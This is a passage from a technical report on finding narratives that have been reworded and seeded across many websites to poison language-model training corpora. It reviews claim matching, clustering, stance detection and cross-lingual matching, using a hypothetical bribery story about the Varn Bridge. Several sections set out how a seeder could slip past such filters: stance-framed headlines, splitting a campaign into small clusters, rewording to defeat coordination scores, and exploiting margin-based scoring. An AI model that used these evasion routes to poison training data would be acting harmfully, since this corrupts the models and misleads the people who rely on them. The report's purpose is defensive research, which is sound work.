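Farquhar and colleagues group ten answers to one question, which form only 45 pairs. A billion documents with ten claims each would contain 10 billion claims, and checking each claim against 20 candidates in both directions would require 400 billion entailment checks. At an assumed 1,000 checks a second, one GPU would need about 111,000 hours, over fifty times the earlier estimate for comparing every pair of a billion document embeddings. Extracting the claims would take still more computation. A developer would probably have to limit the method to groups of documents that a search that needs less computation had already marked as unusually dense.

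As with whole documents, chains of matches can merge claims that have little in common. Pairing each of the 10,000 accusations with each of the 50 debunkings gives 500,000 pairs. If the program tested them all and wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would create about 50 false links, any one of which would be enough to merge the two groups.

Farquhar and colleagues compare each new text with just one member of each existing cluster. This is valid if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. With one accusation as the reference, the program would make only 50 mixed comparisons, and the chance of any error would be about 0.5%. However, the result depends on which text came first. Under the looser rule, if the first text is vague, such as "There was corruption at Varn", accusations that contradict each other can all join its cluster.

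### Adding stance

"Officials deny that the inspectors took bribes" neither implies nor contradicts the accusation, because officials can deny something true. Entailment alone therefore can't link the two. A stance label connects the denial to the accusation without treating them as copies. The program can then delete a document only when another takes the same stance on the same claim. Researchers who follow stories across news sites use stance labels for a related purpose.

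The seeder can use this rule to protect some articles. An article headlined "Ministry denies that Varn inspectors pocketed thousands" may have one sentence about the denial and the rest about the accusation. If a model labels it a denial, the filter won't group it with the other seeded articles and may treat it as a valuable rebuttal. Labelling each passage separately would reduce the risk but require more computation.

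### Stories without a shared claim

Some narratives never state their conclusion. One Varn article could report that the inspectors bought new cars in spring and that the bridge closed in June. Another could report that the repair contract went to a school friend of the minister. A reader may conclude from either article that the government is corrupt. But the articles share no claim for an entailment model to match, and every sentence in them could be true.

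Das, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives*, tried to group stories by how they connect events. They were interested in articles on the same topic with opposite messages, such as those that describe immigration as a boost to the economy and those that describe it as a drain. Their program extracted events as verb-object pairs, then predicted whether one event caused another or came before it. A language model turned each pair of connected events into a sentence, and the program clustered the sentences by their embeddings.

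The program did not find the connections reliably, with F1 scores of 0.59 for connections in time and 0.42 for causes. To check the clusters, Das and colleagues showed people two items from one cluster and one from another and asked which didn't belong. People chose correctly 67.5% of the time for immigration news but only 37.5% of the time for gun control news, compared with 33% for guessing. The annotators thought the gun control stories were too alike to separate. A seeder's articles would be hard to separate from honest reporting on Varn for the same reason, since both would describe many of the same events.

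## What can fact-checkers' claim matching contribute?

Fact-checkers also have to recognise reworded claims, so that they don't spend hours on one that someone has already checked. Finding an existing fact-check for a new post is called claim matching. Researchers have tested it on thousands of real posts and measured how often a search by meaning finds a reworded claim. Work on deduplication mostly lacks such measurements.

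The best claim-matching systems are good at giving a person ten suggestions that include a correct match. They make far too many mistakes to delete text from a web corpus without human review, but a developer could use them to search for a limited list of known stories.

### From political debates to 39 languages

In *That is a Known Lie*, Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) defined the task and released the first datasets for it. A system receives a new claim and ranks already checked claims, putting those that help verify it first. One dataset pairs 768 statements from US political debates and speeches with 16,636 claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. The other pairs 1,000 tweets with claims from Snopes, a site that investigates rumours.

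Fact-checkers can match two claims without each entailing the other. For example, PolitiFact's staff linked the statement "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to an earlier check of whether Clinton wanted "open borders". The earlier check is useful to a journalist, but a filter that treated the two statements as copies would delete a separate claim.

Shaar and colleagues compared an encoder with BM25, an older search formula that scores texts by the words they share. On the debate data, BM25 placed a matching claim among its first ten results 53% of the time, and the encoder did so 48% of the time. Combining the two and searching the full text of the fact-check articles raised the rate to as much as 77%.

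CheckThat!, an annual set of competitions on parts of the fact-checking process, added the task in 2020. Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues extended it to WhatsApp messages in English and four Indian languages in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021). They count two messages as a match if one fact-check could serve both. Some of the messages came from tiplines, phone numbers to which people forward suspicious messages. A tipline that answers automatically needs a yes-or-no decision, so a ranked list is not enough.

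To decide whether two messages match, Kazemi and colleagues set a threshold on cosine similarity. With the same encoder, the best threshold was 0.78 for English (F1 0.88) and 0.96 for Tamil (F1 0.57). A single threshold for a multilingual corpus would therefore be too strict in some languages or too loose in others. The tipline software groups messages automatically only above 0.95 and leaves less similar pairs for fact-checkers to confirm or reject.

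The largest test so far uses MultiClaim, a dataset that Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*. It contains 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages. Fact-checkers linked the posts to the fact-checks, which gave 31,305 pairs.

### Normalise, retrieve, rerank, vote

Most systems use some or all of four steps.

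**Normalisation** rewrites a messy post as one clear claim. For example, it should turn "Unreal!! my cousin drives that road every day and NOW we hear the Varn safety guys got paid off to shut it" into "The Varn Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed". *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced the task with a dataset of over 6,000 posts, and CheckThat! ran it in 20 languages in 2025. The list of fact-checks may need normalising too. *VeriTaS* (2026) reports that the claims in fact-checkers' published data are often incomplete sentences or reveal the verdict, so it used language models to rewrite about 72,000 of them.

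Shortening a post can also make matching worse. In *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Azadi, Zamani and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise posts before the search. With one encoder, the share of posts with a correct fact-check in the first ten results fell from 81% to 74%, and to 65% when a smaller model wrote the summaries. They think the summaries made similar claims even harder to tell apart.

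**Retrieval** compares the post's embedding with the embedding of every checked claim. Developers often fine-tune the encoder on known pairs, using a loss like the one for ordinary sentence encoders. The choice of wrong answers for this training matters a lot. Pikuliak and colleagues used random fact-checks, which the encoder learned to reject almost perfectly after a few passes, suggesting that they were too easy. Later teams added hard negatives, fact-checks that look right but aren't. For a post about Varn, the accusation about the Orle Bridge would be a good hard negative because the encoder would have to separate claims that share nearly all their words.

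**Reranking** uses a stronger model to compare the post with perhaps 50 candidates from the first search. Running that model on the whole list would take too much computation.

**Voting** combines the results of several models. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a fact-check 1/(60 + rank) points in each model's list and adds up the points. A fact-check ranked second in one list and fifth in another gets 1/62 + 1/65, or 0.032. One ranked first in a single list and missing from the other gets only 0.016.

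A language model can also remove irrelevant candidates as a final step. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) reports that Mistral Large removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks, but also 15% of the relevant ones. The wording of the prompt affects this balance. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), the same model rejected 73% of irrelevant pairs and 4% of relevant ones with one prompt, and 91% of irrelevant pairs and 19% of relevant ones with another.

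### SemEval-2025 Task 7

SemEval is a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) organised *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, in which 31 teams submitted systems for the final test. The training data came from MultiClaim, and the test used newer posts, some as recent as March 2024.

In the monolingual track, systems searched only fact-checks in the same language as the post. This track had 4,276 test posts in ten languages, including Polish and Turkish, which the organisers had not announced or provided training data for. In the crosslingual track, systems searched 272,447 fact-checks in all the available languages for each of 4,000 posts. When a post and its fact-check were in different languages, one of them was usually in English.

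Systems returned ten fact-checks for each post, and the organisers scored them by success-at-10:

**success@10 = posts with at least one right fact-check in the first ten / all posts**

The table shows the five best monolingual teams and the organisers' four baselines. The monolingual scores are averages over the ten languages.

| System | Monolingual | Crosslingual |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI | 0.960 | 0.859 |
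| PALI | 0.947 | 0.827 |
| TIFIN India | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| RACAI | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| QUST_NLP | 0.937 | 0.793 |
| Baseline: E5-Large, a multilingual encoder | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| Baseline: BM25 on English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| Baseline: GTR-T5-Large on English translations | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Baseline: an older multilingual encoder | 0.568 | 0.411 |

The top two teams did not publish papers, so detailed methods are known only for teams ranked below them. TIFIN India translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates with a fine-tuned encoder, reranked them with a 72-billion-parameter language model, and merged the two rankings. QUST_NLP used six retrieval models and six rerankers, then took a weighted vote. RACAI fine-tuned one large encoder, used the original languages and skipped reranking, yet scored almost the same as the other two in the monolingual track.

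The feature successful systems most often shared was an encoder fine-tuned on matching pairs, usually with hard negatives. Peng and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that further stages are generally worth adding. Even fine-tuning wasn't essential, since Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, used existing encoders without further training and came seventh in the monolingual track with a score of 0.927.

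The averages combine searches of very different difficulty. PINGAN AI scored a perfect 1.000 in Malay, with 686 fact-checks to search, and 0.916 in English, with 145,287. List size can't be the only reason, because the system scored higher in Spanish (0.974, with 25,440 fact-checks) than in Polish (0.926, with 8,796). But a longer list does give a system more chances to pick a wrong fact-check. When Pikuliak and colleagues enlarged a list from 100 fact-checks to 2,100, a multilingual encoder did worse relative to BM25, which suggests that the encoder gave high scores to more of the irrelevant additions.

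Work published in 2026 has mostly moved to neighbouring problems. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) sets three tasks: finding the scientific source behind a claim, verifying numerical claims, and writing fact-check articles. For the first task, *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that adds a verification step after reranking. For each claim, the system scores 1 if it ranks the right source first, 1/2 if second, and so on, with 0 for anything below fifth. For German, verification raised the average score from 0.685 to between 0.694 and 0.718, depending on the language model, which is a useful but modest gain.

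Clustering the claims themselves is closer to what a developer needs. Panchendrarajan and Míguez (2025) built *MultiClaimNet* for this purpose, and *Claim2Vec* (2026) uses it to test an encoder for claims. The largest part of the dataset has 85,300 fact-checked claims in 78 languages. Its builders used a nearest-neighbour search to find possible matching pairs, then used language models to label them. The labels leave out any matching pair that the search missed, so a test on this dataset could overstate how many reworded claims an encoder finds.

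### What changes in a web corpus

A fact-checker starts with one post and searches a list of known claims for one useful match, whereas a developer curating training text has billions of passages, doesn't know which claims to look for, and needs every copy. Success-at-10 measures how well a search does the fact-checker's job. If a search for the Varn accusation returned one seeded article and nine pages about other bridges, it would count as a complete success despite finding only one of the 10,000 copies.

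Pikuliak and colleagues measured the gap between finding one match and finding all of them. They took 87 posts, collected the top ten results from each of six systems, and judged all 3,390 suggested pairs by hand. The systems found 719 correct pairs, only 96 of which were listed in the dataset. The best system without fine-tuning found at least one correct match for 93% of the posts, but only 59% of the 719 pairs. The 59% is probably too high, because the total leaves out correct pairs that all six systems missed. About half of that system's 870 suggestions were wrong.

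A fact-checker can dismiss five bad suggestions in a minute, but the same error rate would make a system useless for deleting training data. The problem is worse in a web corpus because nearly all of its passages match nothing on the list of claims. Every post in MultiClaim has at least one matching fact-check, so tests on it don't measure how a system behaves when there is no match.

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion passages, and a system wrongly matches an unrelated passage to the Varn accusation once in 10,000 comparisons. The system would produce about 1 million false matches for this one claim. If each of the 10,000 seeded articles has one passage with the accusation and the system finds 9,000 of them, fewer than 1% of its matches are real. The table shows how precision, the share of matches that are real, depends on the false-match rate.

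| False-match rate | False matches | Real matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 9,000 | 99% |

For a story with only 100 copies, the error rate would have to be a hundred times lower to give the same precision. Existing tests are also too small to confirm such rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 10 million comparisons would require checking about 30 million non-matching pairs and finding no mistakes, while Kazemi and colleagues labelled 2,343 pairs in total.

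Adding a language model as a second filter would help, but precision would still be too low. If the model performed as Mistral Large did in the first test above, it would cut the million false matches to 100,000 and the 9,000 real ones to 7,650, leaving precision at only 7%. It would have to reject 99.9% of the false matches to bring precision near 90%.

Deleting a million passages by mistake would remove only 0.01% of the corpus, which might hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly. But Rastogi (2025), describing another competing system in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, found that wrong fact-checks sometimes ranked high because of surface similarities to the post, such as shared names. If the same happened with the Varn accusation, many of the false matches would be about bridges, bribery or the ministry, and they could include most of the honest reporting on Varn. A search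 for 1,000 claims could also remove up to a tenth of the corpus if the false matches didn't overlap.

Web pages are also longer than posts. In Pikuliak and colleagues' tests, performance was best at around 500 characters and declined for longer texts. Splitting pages into passages would help, but it would also create more chances for false matches.

### Searching for a list of known stories

The most realistic use is a watch-list of false narratives that fact-checkers or researchers have already documented. A developer would break each narrative into claims, search the corpus for them, and have a stronger model check the candidate matches.

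This takes much less computation than clustering every claim on the web. Comparing the embeddings of 1,000 claims with those of 10 billion passages requires 10 trillion comparisons, which would take under three minutes on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier for SemDeDup. Computing the embeddings would take far longer, about 2,900 GPU hours at the rate that Tirumala and colleagues reported, if each passage has 130 tokens. Checking a million candidates for each claim would add about 280 hours at 1,000 checks a second, compared with the earlier estimate of 111,000 hours for checking all the claims in a billion documents.

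Even low-precision results could show a developer which claims to investigate. Without deleting anything, people could label a random sample of each claim's matches and estimate how many real copies the search had found. If the estimate was a few dozen, the developer could ignore the claim, but if it was 10,000, someone could investigate who had published the copies.

But a watch-list contains only claims that somebody chose to check. Kazemi and colleagues explain that fact-checkers prefer claims that many people are seeing, and often avoid fringe claims because a fact-check could draw attention to them. This helps a seeder who writes for crawlers. The Varn articles could sit on several hundred sites with almost no human readers, so no fact-checker would have reason to check them. Pikuliak and colleagues also warn that a system trained on fact-checks can pick up the biases of the people who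 choose what to check. Coverage also varies by language. The competition's training data had 85,734 fact-checked claims in English and 382 in Thai.

Fact-checks also come late. Shaar and colleagues cite a study in which over half the spread of some viral claims happened within ten minutes of posting. This delay matters less for training text, because a developer can run the search just before training starts, months after many of the pages appeared, though the search can't use fact-checks published after that.

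A match doesn't show that a passage is false, either, because PolitiFact also checks claims that turn out to be true. A developer would have to keep the verdict with each entry on the list. Even when the claim is false, the closest match could be the fact-check itself, so this search would need stance labels too. Those labels still wouldn't distinguish a seeder's article from a blog post by someone who sincerely believes the story.

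To find claims that were not already on a list, Kazemi and colleagues grouped messages before reading them. They clustered 37,823 messages from a tipline that ran during the 2019 Indian election and found 1,305 groups of two or more, the largest with 213 messages. A journalist examined the 559 groups that had at least five messages. The task was manageable partly because people had sent in the messages as possible misinformation. In a web corpus, the largest groups would more likely be product descriptions, legal notices and ordinary news, and a journalist would have millions of them to read.

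## How do researchers track narratives across thousands of websites?

A watch-list can only find stories that somebody has already checked. To find the rest, a program has to group the text before people decide which groups matter. Hans Hanley, Zakir Durumeric and their colleagues at Stanford University have built systems that group text from thousands of news sites in this way.

These systems can group differently worded text about one event or issue from tens of millions of articles. An event or issue is broader than a claim, so one group may contain an accusation, neutral reports and rebuttals. The systems also rely on publication dates and website ratings, which a developer with a web corpus mostly lacks.

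### From a daily crawl to passages

*Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) tracked stories across sites that earlier studies had labelled as misinformation, conspiracy theory, state propaganda or politically biased. Of the 2,514 sites, 1,334 were still publishing in 2022. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) extended the method to mainstream news, mainly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses how factual news outlets are.

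| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,334 unreliable | 1,003 unreliable, 1,012 mixed, 2,061 reliable |
| Period | January to November 2022 | January 2022 to July 2023 |
| Articles | 1.9 million | 29.0 million |
| Passages | 25.3 million | 428 million |
| Encoder | MPNet | E5 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest F1 on SemEval-2022 Task 8 | 0.809 | 0.793 |
| Clusters kept | 52,036 | 146,212 |
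| Precision in 30 sampled clusters | 98.9% | 99.3% |

In both studies, a program visited every site daily and saved the articles. It split each article into passages of at most 100 words because an article often covers several ideas, which a single embedding for the whole article would have blended together. In the 2023 study, the passages of an average article fell into about five clusters.

The researchers adapted each encoder to the language of news. They ran each passage through the encoder twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time, and trained it to place the two embeddings closer together than embeddings of different passages. The encoder must have learned in its earlier training that two wordings of a story belong together, because this step pairs each passage only with itself.

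### When DP-Means opens a new cluster

The k-means procedure in SemDeDup needs to know the number of clusters in advance, but nobody knows how many stories the news will contain. DP-Means works out the number from a similarity threshold, *λ*. For a passage with embedding *x* and existing cluster centres *μ*₁, *μ*₂ and so on, the rule is:

**If the highest cosine similarity between *x* and any centre is at least *λ*, *x* joins that cluster. If it is lower, *x* can start a new cluster.**

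Suppose *λ* is 0.50. A passage with a similarity of 0.62 to a cluster about the Varn Bridge and 0.41 to one about bribery trials joins the Varn Bridge cluster. If its highest similarity were 0.38, it could start a new cluster. The program then moves the cluster centres and repeats the process, as in k-means.

Hanley and colleagues use a version that compares all the passages with the existing centres before opening a new cluster around the passage furthest from every centre. This lets many processors share the work and avoids creating several clusters for one story. In the 2023 study, the program also started each day with the previous day's centres, so it could add new articles to old stories.

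DP-Means requires every passage to be close to the centre of its cluster, which avoids the long chains of matches that can join unrelated documents. But two passages in a cluster can still be quite far from each other. Similarities multiply as they do along a chain, so two passages that each score 0.50 against the centre may score only 0.25 against each other. In *Specious Sites*, the average similarity to the centre was 0.688, so two passages from the same cluster would have a similarity of about 0.47, well below the study's threshold of 0.60. These looser matches help to gather distant retellings, but they also let in text that makes a different claim.

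After clustering, the researchers discarded any cluster in which at least half the passages came from one site, since these were mostly page headers and author biographies. The 2023 study also dropped clusters with fewer than 25 articles.

To label the remaining clusters, the program picks out words that are much more common in a cluster than elsewhere. It scores each word by pointwise mutual information:

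**PMI = log₂( P(word and cluster) / (P(word) × P(cluster)) )**

If "Varn" makes up one word in 100 within a cluster and one in 10 million overall, its score is log₂(100,000), or about 16.6. A language model then writes a short summary of the cluster.

### How accurate are the clusters?

In both studies, the researchers chose their thresholds using SemEval-2022 Task 8, a set of news article pairs that people had rated by how closely they cover the same story. They tried different thresholds on the English pairs and picked one near the highest F1. For the 2023 study, two experts also judged 2,000 pairs of passages from the crawled sites, and precision at the chosen threshold was 96.29%.

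The rated pairs are whole articles, while the systems compare 100-word passages, so the best threshold for articles may not suit passages. Hanley and colleagues give an example of two passages with a similarity of exactly 0.50. One mentions a fatal crash involving a Tesla Model S and a fire engine, and a later recall. The other is about an investigation into a Tesla Model Y that killed a motorcyclist. The crashes are different, but both passages concern the safety of Tesla's driver assistance.

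That pair may still count as a success, because Hanley and colleagues define a story as documents that address the same event or issue. An issue can be very broad, and many of the clusters are what this report calls topics. The 30 clusters they checked by hand include one with the keywords "eyesight, blindness, blind" and another with "cpu, intel, x86". A precision of 99.3% means that nearly every passage fit the broad subject of its cluster, which is easier to achieve than grouping every passage with its true copies.

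The hand check also measured only precision. It can't show how many passages about a story ended up in other clusters, so it gives no estimate of how many Varn retellings the system would group together.

### Adding stance

Of the 146,212 clusters in the 2025 study, 62.5% contained articles from both reliable and unreliable sites, which often took different views of the same story. About 32% of the unreliable sites' articles opposed Ukraine, for example, compared with 13% of the reliable sites' articles.

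To measure this, the researchers used a model that takes a passage and a noun and labels the passage's stance on the noun as for, against or neutral. The model's F1 was 0.781 on a test with nouns it had not seen in training. They ran it on 96.3 million pairs of passages and keywords, which took the equivalent of 15 days on one GPU.

An article's attitude to a noun is different from its position on a claim. In the Varn cluster, the model might label a seeded article as against "inspectors". But it should give the same label to an honest report that criticises the inspectors for missing rust, and it might label a dry rebuttal of the bribery claim as neutral. A filter that collapsed articles with the same label could still delete the honest report's separate claim about the rust.

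### Stories that reach mainstream sites

Hanley and colleagues used an algorithm called NETINF to infer which sites pick up stories from which others, based on the order in which they publish. It assumes that each site took a given story from exactly one other site and that short delays are more likely than long ones. It then adds links between sites one at a time, choosing whichever link most improves how well the network explains the timing across all the clusters.

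The table gives the share of each group's copied stories that NETINF traced to unreliable sites.

| Stories | Reliable sites | Mixed sites | Unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| Those published mostly by unreliable sites | 44% | 53% | 75% |
| Anti-Ukraine | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Anti-vaccine | 51% | 66% | 81% |

Most stories on reliable sites seem to start somewhere other than unreliable sites, but unreliable sites supply about half of the anti-Ukraine and anti-vaccine coverage that reliable sites pick up. Reliable sites also took almost eight days longer than average to pick up stories from unreliable sites.

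These estimates of copying rely on timing alone, so two newsrooms that independently cover the same event can look like a source and a copier. The average delay was 38.4 days, which is very long for news, so many of the supposed copies are probably later articles about a lasting issue.

Among reliable sites, Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine material, showed the strongest inferred influence from anti-vaccine coverage. A site that quotes a claim to examine it can therefore look as if it has adopted the claim.

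The same method did uncover a real network when the researchers grouped sites by their inferred links. The network's 338 sites had names such as South Indy News and appeared to cover local news, but they all belonged to one company, Metric Media, and largely repeated the same text. The Varn seeder also uses several hundred sites, so grouping sites by what they publish and when could expose its sites even if every article were worded differently.

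### More than 40,000 sites in many languages

Hanley (2025), in *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online*, outlines a larger system that crawls over 40,000 news sites around the world. It refreshes its list of sites every three months using Common Crawl's index and a service that classifies domains. The two-page thesis proposal gives no accuracy figures for clusters from these sites, and the system's multilingual stance detection was unfinished.

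*Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) describes the encoder in more detail. A Matryoshka embedding, named after the Russian nesting dolls, still works when a program uses only its first part. Here, the program compares the first 192 of the 768 numbers to tell whether two articles share a broad theme, the first 384 to tell whether they share a topic, and all 768 to tell whether they cover the same story. It forms themes first, then divides each theme into topics and each topic into stories. At each level, it merges two groups if each is the other's nearest neighbour and they are similar enough.

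This encoder's training is closer to what a developer would need. Hanley and Durumeric had GPT-4o rewrite each article three times, each in the style of a different website, without changing its meaning, and trained the encoder to treat the versions as the same story. They also replaced the names in 10,000 English articles and trained the encoder to rate the results as only somewhat similar to the originals. In the Varn case, this training should place the retellings closer together and the accusation about the Orle Bridge further away. GPT-4o's translations extended the training to 54 languages.

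The system had an F1 of 0.795 for grouping SemEval-2022 Task 8 articles about the same story, compared with 0.608 for the widely used tool BERTopic with the same encoder. For topics and themes, the scores were 0.816 and 0.849. The test used ordinary news articles, so it doesn't measure recall on text reworded to avoid detection.

Adding rewrites, changed names and translations to the training data improved results on the translated test but worsened them on the original test. With the first 384 numbers of the embedding, the correlation with human ratings on the original test was 0.835 for an encoder trained without these additions and 0.792 for one trained with them. Hanley and Durumeric didn't test the rewrites separately, so the rewrites' contribution is unknown.

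### Choosing from a fixed list

Another approach is to train a classifier to assign each article to narratives from a fixed list. SemEval-2025 Task 10, a competition on this problem, used 2,419 news documents in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. Its list groups specific narratives about the war in Ukraine and climate change under broader ones.

People find these labels hard to apply consistently. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement scores of 0.571 for the broad categories and 0.480 for the specific ones among the people who labelled PolyNarrative, the dataset behind the task. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier's score against such labels therefore depends partly on whose judgement it matches.

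Tonneau and colleagues point out that these labels show which narrative an article belongs to, but not whether the article supports it. A fixed list of labels, like a watch-list, also has no entry for a story as obscure as the Varn Bridge.

Upravitelev and colleagues compared ways to generate narrative labels directly from the text. In one, a language model extracts claims, a program clusters their embeddings, and a language model labels each cluster. The program discards clusters below a minimum size. With the default minimum of 25, 83% of the labels for the PolyNarrative dataset were about Ukraine and 2.1% were about climate change, although climate change is one of its two main topics. Lowering the minimum to 15 raised climate change's share to 34%. Lowering it to 2 produced 4,069 labels, too many for people to check.

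They also tried linking claims, people and events in a network and labelling its closely connected parts. This method kept both topics at every setting they tried. On PolyNarrative, 38% of the labels in one version came from a single claim, and judges recognised many of these as disinformation narratives. The judges were two of the paper's authors, so this result needs independent confirmation.

Missing a claim that appears only once matters little to a developer looking for mass repetition, but a minimum cluster size could hide a large campaign. A seeder could divide 10,000 articles among 500 stories, with 20 articles each, all below the 25-article minimum in *Specious Sites*. Each story would be repeated much less, but all 500 could support the same conclusion about the government.

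### Signs of coordination on Telegram and Reddit

Finding many texts about one story doesn't show that anyone coordinated them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, looked for signs of coordination in 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. They divided the data into six sets about events such as the war in Ukraine and measured four things for each source:

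- Semantic sameness (*H*) is the average cosine similarity between pairs of messages, from a sample of up to 800.
- Burstiness (*B*) is (*σ* − *μ*)/(*σ* + *μ*), where *μ* is the average time between posts and *σ* is its standard deviation. It is high when posts come in sudden bursts.
- Phrase repetition (*R*) is how far a source's 100 most common three-word phrases overlap with those of other channels.
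- Lexical diversity (*D*) is the share of different words in each stretch of 500.

They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and combined them into a coordination score, 0.25 × (*H* + *B* + *R* − *D*). They subtracted diversity (*D*) because they expected templated or machine-written text to have a narrower vocabulary.

Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, had the highest semantic sameness of the Telegram channels in most event sets, but it ranked last among them on the combined score in every set. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single indicator is enough to detect coordination.

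Semantic sameness is unreliable by itself. A Reddit community about defence scored higher on it than Rybar did, which the researchers attribute to the community's specialist vocabulary. But Rybar's low combined score is weak evidence that the combination works better. Rybar writes in Russian, which has more word forms than English, so its lexical diversity looks higher. It also shares almost no three-word phrases with channels that write in English. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that comparing lexical diversity across languages is invalid, but the combined score still includes that comparison. They had no labelled examples of coordination to test against, so Rybar could be a coordinated source that the score missed.

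A seeder who rewords every article could get the same result. A source with the highest sameness, the most varied vocabulary, the steadiest schedule and no shared phrases would score 0.25 × (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0, out of a maximum of 0.75. Two of the four measures depend on wording, which the Varn seeder changes.

### Applying these methods to a training corpus

A developer could apply passage-level clustering to a web corpus with few changes to the method. DP-Means doesn't require a list of stories to look for, and discarding clusters dominated by one site would remove much repeated page text. The Varn articles should remain after that step because they appear across several hundred sites.

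The computation would be heavy but possible. Clustering 428 million passages took the equivalent of 12 days on one GPU. Clustering 10 billion would take about 280 days on one GPU if the number of clusters and the number of passes over the data stayed the same. If the number of clusters grew in proportion to the text, it would take about 18 years on one GPU, or a week on roughly 940 GPUs.

The results would also take far too long to read. The 2025 study produced about one cluster for every 200 articles. At that rate, a billion documents would produce 5 million clusters, and a person who spent one minute on each summary would need more than 80,000 hours to read them all. A developer could instead run the slower claim-level method only on dense clusters that span many little-known sites.

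Publication dates are harder to replace. Hanley and colleagues extract one from each page, and both NETINF and the burstiness measure need reliable dates. A crawl date shows only that a page existed by then, and a seeder can put any publication date on an article. Without good dates, a developer could still see that 300 sites published the Varn story but would struggle to tell which published it first.

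The site lists don't transfer well either. Hanley and colleagues note that unreliable news sites are often short-lived, and their system can follow a new site only after someone adds it. The Varn sites might never appear on a list. The researchers also chose their thresholds on news, but a web corpus includes forum answers, travel advice and product pages. A developer would need new labelled pairs from these kinds of text to test whether a similarity of 0.50 means anything there.

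## Can translation carry a narrative past the filter?

Translating a story changes all its wording, so filters that compare wording can't link the translations. Many pipelines also never compare text across languages. Multilingual encoders can find translations very accurately in well-covered languages, but they do much worse in some languages with little data, where a seeder can also more easily supply a large share of the text.

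### Deduplication one language at a time

In German, the Varn accusation becomes "Die Varn-Brücke wurde geschlossen, weil ihre Prüfer bestochen wurden". It shares no word sequence with the English sentence, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) extended the FineWeb pipeline to over 1,000 other languages and produced a dataset of about 5 billion documents. A classifier sorted the documents by language, and MinHash then compared them only within each language. English text stays in the original FineWeb, so neither pipeline compares an English page with its translation. Alrashed and Orabona also ran MinHash separately for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi.

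Processing one language at a time loses almost nothing as long as the filter compares wording, but it would matter if a developer switched to comparing meaning.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues also repeat some documents up to ten times, depending on how many near-duplicates each one had. In French, the quality filters most often removed pages with no copies or very many, so the pages in between get the extra repeats. A fully reworded article counts as a page with no copies, so a seeder might gain by also posting each French article unchanged on a few other sites.

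### How an encoder matches translations

In *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) looked for translated sentence pairs to train translation software. They trained an encoder to turn a sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder to produce the translation from that embedding and a label for the target language. All languages shared one encoder, which received no label for the input language, and this pushed it to give translations similar embeddings. They then discarded the decoder and released the method in a toolkit called LASER.

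Other encoders, such as Google's LaBSE, train directly on translated pairs, much as ordinary sentence encoders train on paraphrases. *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019) uses this training and reports that averaging a document's sentence embeddings was enough to match whole translated documents from the United Nations.

A fixed similarity threshold works badly for this task, because some sentences are close to many others. Artetxe and Schwenk instead divide a pair's similarity by the average similarity of each sentence to its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language:

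**score(*x*, *y*) = cos(*x*, *y*) / ½(average for *x*'s neighbours + average for *y*'s neighbours)**

They give two French sentences as an example. The scores in the last column assume that the averages are the same in both directions.

| French sentence | Similarity of its four nearest English sentences | Score of the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| A list of farm products, with no correct translation among the four | 0.818, 0.817, 0.814, 0.808 | 1.00 |
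| A remark that something can safely be ignored, with the correct translation first | 0.737, 0.499, 0.498, 0.488 | 1.33 |

The wrong match has the higher cosine similarity, but the right match stands out from its neighbours. Scoring matches by how much they stand out raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.95 on a German-English test where 2 to 3% of sentences had translations. On the final test sets for German, French, Russian and Chinese, F1 was between 0.92 and 0.96.

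The method also works on large collections. *WikiMatrix* (2019) describes using it to extract from Wikipedia 135 million sentence pairs in 1,620 language pairs. Meta researchers later applied it to Common Crawl text in CCMatrix.

However, Artetxe and Schwenk note that the scoring penalises sentences with many paraphrases in the corpus, which they considered rare and harmless. A reworded campaign consists of such sentences. If a seeded English sentence has a similarity of 0.80 to its four nearest German neighbours, all of them seeded, and the same is true in the other direction, the score is 1.00 and the program would treat the pair like the list of farm products.

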